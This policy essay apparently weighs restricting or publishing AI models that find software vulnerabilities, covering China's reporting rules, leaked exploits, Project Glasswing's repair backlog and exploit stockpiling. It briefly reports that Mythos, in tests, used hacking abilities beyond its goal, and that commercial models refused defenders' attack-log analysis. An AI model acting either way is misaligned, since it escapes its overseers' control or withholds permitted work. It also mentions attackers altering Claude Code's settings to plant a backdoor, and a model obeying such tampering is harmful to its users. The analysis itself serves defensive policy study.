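China can also learn of vulnerabilities by requiring companies to report them. Under regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that provides network products in China must report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Fixing a serious flaw often takes weeks, so the ministry will usually know about it before customers can protect themselves. The regulations also limit researchers' freedom to publish flaws before a fix is available or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

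*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced what happens to the reports. It found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, and that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, can get access to them this way. This is good evidence that reports reach an intelligence service, but it doesn't show which reports the service has used in an attack.

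Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* suggested that the growing use of zero-days by Chinese groups probably reflected the first full year of the reporting requirement. The timing fits, but Chinese groups were also gaining experience and Chinese researchers were finding more flaws. Nobody outside the Chinese government can confidently trace a particular exploit to a particular report.

Chinese authorities expect to hear about flaws early. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the code. Chinese media reported in December that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

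AI makes this arrangement more useful to the state in two ways. Companies that search their own products with AI will find more flaws and so have more to report. An intelligence service that receives a report then has to turn the flaw into an exploit. That used to take a skilled person, but GLM-5.3 can now do some of the work. The service wouldn't need a model that is good at finding flaws, because other people would already have found them.

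The rule may also apply to flaws that American models find. Several Project Glasswing partners sell products in China. If the 48-hour duty covers a flaw that one of them discovers with Mythos, the Chinese government could learn about it through a programme meant to give defenders a head start. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and companies may interpret their duties differently.

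Few other states could copy the arrangement. It works because China has a large technology industry and a market that foreign companies don't want to leave. A small state that imposed the same rule would receive far fewer reports.

### Tools that changed hands

States have also acquired exploits that other states built. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit that took control of Windows computers over a network. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

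WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, appeared on 12 May. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June, and the two governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It targeted Ukraine but spread around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

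The two attacks used the same leaked exploit, and the difference between them supports Smeets's argument. WannaCry's makers left in a mechanism that let a researcher stop the outbreak by registering a web address, and the attack earned very little ransom for its size. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya had studied their target and prepared a way in. They broke into the maker of an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, delivered NotPetya as a software update, and used EternalBlue to spread it further. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* makes the related point that past operations often look messier and less successful than press coverage suggested.

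At least one group had some of the NSA's tools before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a Chinese group, had used versions of them since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its versions from traces of an NSA attack. A state that uses an exploit risks giving it to a target who is watching closely.

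An insider can also sell exploits. Peter Williams was a general manager at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

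A few days later, in March 2026, Google described Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits arranged into five complete attacks. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them. By the summer a suspected Russian spy group had placed the kit on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals were using it on fake financial sites. Former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. That makes Williams an obvious suspect for the leak, but nobody has publicly proved that he sold this kit.

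| Tools | Starting point | Next known user | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Public release, April 2017 | North Korea (WannaCry), May 2017 | 4 weeks |
| EternalBlue | Public release, April 2017 | Russia (NotPetya), June 2017 | About 10 weeks |
| Trenchant's exploits | First theft, 2022 | Russian broker | Sales continued until 2025 |
| Coruna | Surveillance customer, February 2025 | Suspected Russian spies, summer 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
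| Coruna | Suspected Russian spies, summer 2025 | Chinese criminals, late 2025 | 4 to 6 months |

The intervals for EternalBlue start when anyone could download it, while those for Coruna depend on when Google noticed each user, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, tools spread fastest once they were public, as open-weight models do. Private transfers took months or went undetected for years.

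Acquiring an existing hacking tool was much faster than building an equivalent. North Korea needed four weeks to use an exploit that the NSA had reportedly kept for more than five years. Coruna's later users could attack iPhones with a kit they would have struggled to write. By then Apple had fixed the flaws in newer versions of its software, but many people had not updated their phones.

A leaked model can keep finding new flaws, so no single patch would undo the loss. A leaked exploit, by contrast, loses value as people install the patch, and its owner can tell the software's maker which flaw to fix, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue.

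AI hasn't ended this trade. GTG-20006 automated much of its work but still used DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit that Google had already seen several other groups use. Anthropic found the kit among the group's tools.

### What different attackers gain

The strongest cyber powers mainly gain speed from AI. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole a drone maker's software and spent several days working out how the drone's vision system was built. It reached some people through hotel Wi-Fi providers, and it combined hotel guest records with data from stolen devices to choose whom to target next. Russia already had experienced hackers who knew from the war what to look for, and AI let them handle more victims and replace detected tools faster.

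A larger supply of exploits could still change how such states behave. An agency with three exploits for a browser will save them for important targets, because each use risks exposing the exploit. If it can replace them in a week, it can risk using them on a minor official or a journalist. It still needs people to read the data it collects, though models can do some of the sorting.

Iran and North Korea are in between, because both have experienced operators but neither has developed a leading model. Feike Hacquebord of TrendAI argues that state-backed attackers don't need to own the most advanced models if they can access them. North Korea has the most to gain, since it steals money on a large scale and can pursue many poorly defended companies at once. Hindustan Times reports that a suspected North Korean group targeting cryptocurrency platforms has attacked through an AI tool, altering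 Claude Code's settings so that it installed a backdoor when the victim opened it.

AI could give weaker states a hacking capability they lacked, though only against poorly defended targets. The best evidence comes from a lone French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. Using stolen access to Claude, this person went after 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. One method used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress website software. If one person can do that in the spring of 2026, a government with a few competent engineers can probably spy on its opponents or a badly protected neighbour without buying a surveillance company's product.

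This is still a prediction. The state intrusions described here are all linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which were among the few active cyber powers before AI agents existed. Google warned in a September report that AI gives attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). But reaching many targets is easier than getting into a well-defended one and staying there. Military sabotage requires a rehearsed plan, copies of the target's equipment and coordination with the armed forces, so a newcomer gains little from a model alone.

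Hired groups may gain the most from AI for their size. A contractor can leave the choice of targets and the use of the results to its client, so it doesn't need much of the organisation that a cyber command does. GTG-10007 included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Its members targeted about 50 organisations, maintained a private collection of exploits, and ran 13 AI agents that gathered public material of interest to Chinese intelligence. Anthropic doesn't claim that the state employed them.

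AI has narrowed the gap in skill between criminals and state hackers in attacks that use stolen passwords and unpatched machines. It has done much less to help a small group wait undetected inside a well-defended network, or build the kind of access that Russia had prepared for NotPetya. Anthropic's conclusion that intent now distinguishes state hackers from criminals more than sophistication does therefore goes too far, as does CyberScoop's report that AI had removed the states' advantage in skill. Anthropic acknowledges that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

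## How much a head start is worth

Withholding a model mainly delays those who have no other way to get a comparable one. A state that can train, copy or download a substitute loses some time, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, with no research team or computing budget, may lose much more. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically.

### Who has to wait

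Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software.

If a developer withholds its model, each adversary or defender gets an adequate substitute at a random time. For anyone still waiting, the chance of getting one in the next week stays the same. Commey writes this constant rate as λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

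Closing one route to a substitute doesn't achieve much while the others stay open, because the rates of independent routes add together. Suppose a state has a rate of 0.5 a year for building its own model, 0.3 for downloading one and 0.15 for stealing one. Its total rate is 0.95, which gives it a 38% chance of having a substitute within six months. If the developer made theft impossible, the rate would drop to 0.80 and the chance to 33%.

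Commey again uses a total rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, and uses 0.70 for distributed defenders. The defenders' chance of having a substitute within six months is 1 − e^(−0.70 × 0.5), or 30%. Within a year, the chance is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

Commey calls this result access inversion. Under restriction, adversaries can expect to have the capability for longer than defenders if, and only if, they acquire it at a higher rate. With his discount rate, which gives near years more weight than distant ones, the adversaries' advantage is worth about two months. Publishing the model would also increase defenders' access more than adversaries'. At six months, it would raise defenders' chance of having the capability by 70 percentage points and adversaries' chance by 62.

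That alone is not a reason to publish, because publication is irreversible. Opportunistic attackers also have almost no other route to the capability, so publication would raise their chance of getting it by nearly 100 percentage points. And the capability may be worth more to one side than the other. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still helps adversaries more because they get five times as much use out of the model.

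### The chance of a fix in time

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing it. This gives a defender a head start only if they have protection in place before the public release and before adversaries get a substitute.

Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender gets protection in place, λ the adversaries' rate, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability density for the defender finishing at time t is μe^(−μt). The chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives the defender's chance of success:

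μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defender would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them would finish before the window closes.

Suppose a defender takes six months on average (μ = 2), λ is 0.95, and the window lasts half a year. The fraction is then 0.68 and the part in brackets is 0.77, so their product is about 52%. The table changes one input at a time.

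| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Window of three months | 35% |
| Window of a year | 64% |
| Defender half as fast (μ = 1) | 32% |
| Defender twice as fast (μ = 4) | 74% |
| Adversaries half as fast (λ = 0.475) | 57% |
| Adversaries twice as fast (λ = 1.9) | 44% |

In this example, the defender's speed matters most. Even if adversaries never got a substitute, the defender would finish within the six months only 63% of the time. A longer window raises the chance of success, but never above 68%. Commey gives a more extreme case in which adversaries need three months on average and the defender needs two years. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window barely improves on that.

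The assumption of constant rates is unrealistic. A rival that has to train a model is unlikely to have one in the first week and much more likely to have one after several months. GLM-5.3's parameters came out about 4.8 months after the Mythos announcement. If that were the adversaries' average wait under a constant rate (λ = 2.5), the chance of success in the example would be 40%. If they all got a substitute on exactly that date, the average wait would be the same, but the chance of success would be 55%.

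The other assumptions also fit the events of 2026 badly. Commey treats the waiting times as independent, but an open-weight release reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. He also treats access as all or nothing, whereas GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits but seems to have been weaker at long attacks. And the formula covers only one fix, though an attacker may need only one open flaw among many. If each of a thousand flaws had a 52% chance of repair in time, about 480 would still be open.

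Commey says his inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The lag between two models' release dates doesn't give λ, because a state might have a secret model or need months to make use of a public one. Nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, though Project Glasswing provides some evidence.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing worked best where the organisation with the model also owned the code. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

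Microsoft, another partner, had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The year before, it had averaged around 100 a month. These fixes can't all be credited to Mythos Preview, because Microsoft and outside researchers also use other AI tools. Anthropic's report doesn't give the share of the partners' 10,000 flaws that they had repaired.

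The public record for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, is more detailed and shows much worse results. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the early figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
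|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between May and November. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more.

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. The most persistent critic of these results has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In September, Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings. His figure makes the record look worse than it is because most of the findings are possible flaws flagged by a model and not checked by a person.

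Garrity's complaint about the record-keeping is harder to answer. Anthropic also keeps a ledger that lists each finding separately. In November the ledger showed 217 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that only 15 of the findings added to the ledger since September were marked as fixed. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's questions by publication. Schneier had already objected in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to take the company's word for the rest.

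The dashboard gives a rough upper limit for μ in open-source software. If all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of those flaws by November. At a rate of 2 a year, they would have fixed 59%. The rate was therefore probably no higher than about 1.1 a year, and using 1.1 instead of 2 in the worked example lowers the chance of success from 52% to 34%. The limit could be somewhat too low, because some of the May reports may have been duplicates and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. But it also leaves out the time before anyone reports a flaw and the time users take to install the patch, and including these delays would lower it.

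### How serious the flaws are

Claude often rates flaws as more serious than people do. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's May report, reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. That is much lower than the 89% exact agreement Anthropic published at launch, which came from a small sample.

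The maintainers' ratings have problems too. They usually come from published advisories, so they may not represent the flaws that haven't been fixed yet, and maintainers might play down flaws in their own programs. But even if the maintainers are right, about half of these flaws are serious.

The dispute over false alarms is partly about definitions. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Maintainers still have to read duplicate reports, so the figure overstates how many of the findings are useful to them.

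Findings are worse when nobody checks them first. In November the curl project received 45 reports from Anthropic's new automated scanning service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Other projects may get better results, because curl's code had already been searched unusually thoroughly.

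### Why repair is slow

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched, so it leaves out those still unpatched. Most of the delay is time spent waiting for a person to deal with the flaw.

Findings wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Six outside firms reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write reports. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many more.

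The maintainer then has to check the report, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, write an advisory and discuss it with the person who reported it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that this work took up almost all his working days, although the reports were better than ever. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break Stenberg announced in *Category Archives* as the "curl summer of bliss".

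Other projects had the same trouble. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), messages to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

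In October, Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves some of the backlog to the maintainers. It said it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. The dashboard's November figure for such reports was lower, at 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

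A finished patch protects only the people who install it. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, but attackers can now move much faster. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Publishing a patch can therefore put people who install it late in more danger for a few weeks, even when the maintainer finished it well ahead of any attacker.

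Most of this work needs money and people more than it needs extra time. Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that is supposed to check reports and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement included no results on how quickly anyone fixed flaws.

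### The case for wider access

Supporters of wider access can point out that restricting access doesn't keep a flaw secret. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to other computers, have repeatedly seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday reports that the developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. In Anthropic's ledger, Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If defenders with other tools can find these flaws, attackers probably can too, and every month a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue gives them more time.

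Code owners can also patch quickly with models already on sale. In three weeks, companies used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. This suggests giving an ordinary model to the people responsible for the code can get more flaws fixed than having outsiders search it with a better one.

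Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is good evidence that defenders need a model that will handle dangerous material, but much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted private model for emergencies or arrange special access in advance.

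A developer's own interests are another reason for suspicion. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. Developers of open models have the opposite bias, since publishing their models gains them users while the misuse mostly harms other people.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for restricting a model is that publishing it helps attackers who have nothing comparable. If a stronger model were free to download, more people could do what the French-speaking activist did with stolen access to Claude. Even removable filters would deter some of them.

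Commey's simulations show how much depends on this group. He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing the model's parameters with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of cases, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares mostly reflect the ranges he chose for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

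In this model, at least, the case for controlled access depends more on the harm casual attackers would do than on how soon a state catches up. Controlled access won in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Faster adversaries made less difference, reducing controlled access's share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

Glasswing's record also supports the case for restriction. Overloaded maintainers gain little from another thousand people searching the same code, whereas an attacker can ignore the backlog of unrepaired flaws and concentrate on one good one. Publication would therefore help attackers immediately, but help defenders only as fast as they can make repairs. This argument is weaker for companies such as Mozilla that can fix their own code, and it would weaken further if the new repair projects work.

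The number of real attacks does not yet support either side. Bressers (2026), in *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity*, says that researchers recorded far more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. By November, roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, and only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Restriction may have helped, but attackers may also have already had enough old flaws to use. Some attacks that used new flaws will not yet be known.

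Restricting a model is also worth less once a state has a substitute, because the restriction then denies that state nothing and can be justified only if it stops weaker attackers. At the end of August, GLM-5.3 came close to giving any state that could run it a substitute for restricted models in browser exploitation. Z.ai, not Anthropic, ended the head start for that skill. Restricting newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can still delay states, because no public open-weight model has matched them.

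## Why a silent developer can be more dangerous

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected defenders a head start. If a silent developer had built the same model first, defenders would have had no particular reason to prepare for it. Silence could also let the developer keep the vulnerabilities it finds instead of getting them repaired, and prevent outsiders from testing the model and its safeguards. It could hide accidents and thefts from people who could respond, and spare the developer public pressure to be careful.

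These claims are about the effects of silence, so the fair comparison is between two equally careful developers, one open and one silent. Whether silent developers tend to be less careful is a separate question.

### Warning the defenders

An announcement can get powerful people to act quickly. Soon after Anthropic announced its model, the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about it (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). If a developer stays silent, officials who don't know its model exists can't give such a warning.

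But a warning seems to help much less without access to the model. Mosk used public vulnerability records to compare the large American companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the number of flaws disclosed by the companies with access more than doubled relative to the excluded companies. The Chinese companies had heard the same announcement and could search for flaws with Chinese models, but their disclosures did not rise comparably. They may have responded in ways that don't appear in these records, such as installing patches faster.

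WannaCry is another reason not to expect too much from warnings, since it spread around the world two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

A developer can also warn people privately. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report, published on 10 April, that Anthropic had alerted US officials at least a month earlier. According to Mosk, the launch partners were already using the model in March, when their disclosures nearly doubled. So defenders got some of the benefit before the announcement, and a developer that never announced its model could have provided that part too.

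The weakness of private warnings is that the developer chooses who gets them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier's website, notes that the makers of widely used software got access first, while specialists in medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software mostly did not. The essay could argue for wider access because the model's existence was known. If only the developer, a few vendors and a government know about a capability, a hospital can't ask for help defending against it.

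### Keeping vulnerabilities

A developer with a strong model can report the flaws it finds or keep them for later use. Openness doesn't guarantee that it will report them. Anthropic reported only a small share of the possible flaws it found in open-source software, but outsiders could see the backlog and complain about it. If a silent developer kept a thousand flaws, outsiders couldn't object because they wouldn't know.

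Governments faced this choice long before AI. In the United States, agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The decision depends partly on rediscovery, the chance that someone else will independently find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else finds it, but leaves the agency's own citizens exposed if a hostile state does.

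The best-known evidence for keeping flaws secret comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, whose owner they call BUSBY. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after someone first finds the flaw. A quarter last less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

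To measure rediscovery, they imagined the owner clearing out dead exploits at regular intervals and calculated the share of the collection that outsiders had found and disclosed since the last clear-out. The median was under 1% with clear-outs every 90 days and 5.7% with yearly ones. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. A rediscovery rate quoted without its time period can therefore make the risk look tiny or very large.

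Even the yearly figure of 5.7% is less reliable than it looks. If exploits were lost at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of them a year, more than twice as many. Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures in different ways, and the yearly results varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than the median.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher estimate from public records. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, and 340 flaws (12.7%) met that definition. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

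OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but its records were poor. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, and the project credited only one of them. Chrome's records overcounted duplicates, because some came from Google's own automated testing or from the same person reporting twice. Herr and colleagues removed these in a revision three months after first publishing the study, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

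The method probably still undercounts rediscovery, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

The two studies looked at different people. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to keep, perhaps with unusual methods, while the people in the second study were mostly looking for flaws to report, in some of the most heavily searched software in the world. Experience in the exploit trade also varies. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, a practitioner whose company, Exodus, had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer. He thought the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

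Neither study measures the most important rate, how often a hostile group working in secret finds a flaw that someone else is keeping. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND figures. Ablon and Bogart thought two secret groups might find the same flaws more often than their figures suggest, because they use similar techniques, or less often, because each needs only a few flaws in any one target. The only direct evidence is limited and comes from the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools. Attackers had already been using one of five serious vulnerabilities in those tools before the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against trusting it because nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection leaked.

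The number of flaws that others find depends as much on the size of the collection as on the rate. The Intercept (2017) reported that Jason Healey of Columbia University thought the US government's stockpile was about as large as BUSBY's, although critics had suspected it held thousands of zero-days. If the government kept 207 flaws, others would find about 12 of them in a year at the lower rate and about 26 at the higher one.

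The harm from those discoveries depends on who makes them. In both studies, the people who found the flaws reported them, which usually leads to a repair. An attacker would exploit them instead, and the public might not learn of it for a long time. An earlier study cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

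All of this applies to the intelligence agencies of democracies, which are among the most likely silent developers. Oversight by courts and legislators may make such an agency more careful, but a citizen whose phone has an unrepaired flaw is just as exposed. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his study suggested, agencies should keep fewer vulnerabilities or face more aggressive scrutiny.

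The best counterargument is that reporting one flaw may do little to protect people. Ablon and Bogart explain that the public gains little from each repair if software has so many flaws that an attacker can usually find another. They also think flaws may be so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to find the same one. Both possibilities depend on how well people can search for flaws, which AI has changed.

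### What AI does to rediscovery

AI has probably made rediscovery more common. Ablon and Bogart noted in 2017 that people could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, if they all searched with the same techniques. Many people now search the same open-source code with a handful of leading models, so the Linux developers' complaint about repeated reports of the same flaws is unsurprising.

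Old flaws no longer look as safe to keep secret either. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 vulnerability records from the past decade and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived at least ten years in widely used code became several times more common. A stockpile of exploits that last 6.9 years on average depends on flaws like these staying hidden.

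The overlap won't be complete, because the flaws a search finds depend partly on luck, as they did in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Two people using the same model on the same program may find different flaws, especially if one can afford many more attempts.

A silent developer with the best model can also find flaws that nobody else's tools can find yet, an advantage that BUSBY lacked. The advantage ends when a follower catches up. Suppose an intelligence agency had a model as good as Mythos Preview in January 2026 and kept 200 flaws. Few people could have found the same flaws before March, by which time Glasswing's launch partners were using Mythos Preview. Those partners might then have found some, and by the end of August anyone who could run GLM-5.3 might have found more. The agency would have recorded very little rediscovery at first, then a lot in a short time. A yearly average such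 as 5.7% would have been a poor guide to when it should start reporting.

AI also makes each exploit easier to replace. This could make a silent developer more willing to report flaws, because it loses less by reporting one if it can quickly find another. But easier searching could also let it build up a much larger collection of exploits than before.

Attack records don't yet show that AI-assisted defenders are finding the flaws attackers hold. Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Mosk attributes this to defenders finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. When companies disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls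 by more than half whether or not defenders are finding the flaws attackers hold.

If defenders had been depleting attackers' stockpiles, the number should have fallen, unless attackers had plenty of other flaws to use. The data cover only a few months, so a decline could still come. So far, they suggest that attackers were not about to use most of the extra flaws defenders found. This makes keeping a flaw secret look less dangerous than the duplicate reports do.

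Reporting every flaw wouldn't get every flaw repaired either. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI can rapidly increase the number of reports without a matching increase in maintainers' time and money. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in how long a fix takes after a report. If a silent state programme suddenly reported all the flaws it had collected to volunteer maintainers, most would have to wait for repair.

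Most of the harm from keeping flaws secret therefore comes from the few that are serious, that the developer already has a working exploit for, and that the software's maker could fix quickly. A developer that stays silent about such a flaw in a popular browser leaves hundreds of millions of people exposed to anyone else who finds it. A minor flaw in a program maintained by an overworked volunteer might have gone unfixed even if the developer had reported it.

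### Testing, accidents and public pressure

Outside tests have been useful because developers' claims are often incomplete or too generous. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was worse at coding than Z.ai had claimed. Even Anthropic, which published far more than most developers, left out information that outsiders needed. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* says the public saw a "highlight reel" of successes without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Agreement on how serious the flaws were was also lower after reviewers had checked many more reports.

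A public announcement is neither necessary nor sufficient for independent tests. 360 announced Tulongfeng, but nobody outside the company could verify what it could do. A developer that says nothing publicly could still let AISI or CAISI test its model in confidence. That would give the developer an independent check on its safeguards, but other developers and defenders would learn nothing from the results. An intelligence agency can use its own testers, though they would be judging their own employer's safeguards.

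If a developer keeps an accident secret, other developers may learn of the danger only by having a similar accident themselves. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's safety tests, Mythos sometimes used its hacking abilities to achieve some other goal in ways that surprised its creators. A rival developer that reads this can watch for the same behaviour before giving its own model access to a network.

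The risk of theft is a stronger argument against silence. A silent agency that loses an exploit can limit the damage by privately warning one software maker, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue. If it lost a model, many more people would need a warning, and warning them would reveal that the model existed. The agency would therefore have a reason to stay silent when others most needed the information.

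Open developers don't always report accidents promptly either. The public learned of the unauthorised access to Mythos from Bloomberg News, two weeks after it happened. But reporters and officials already knew that the model existed, so they could ask who had access to it.

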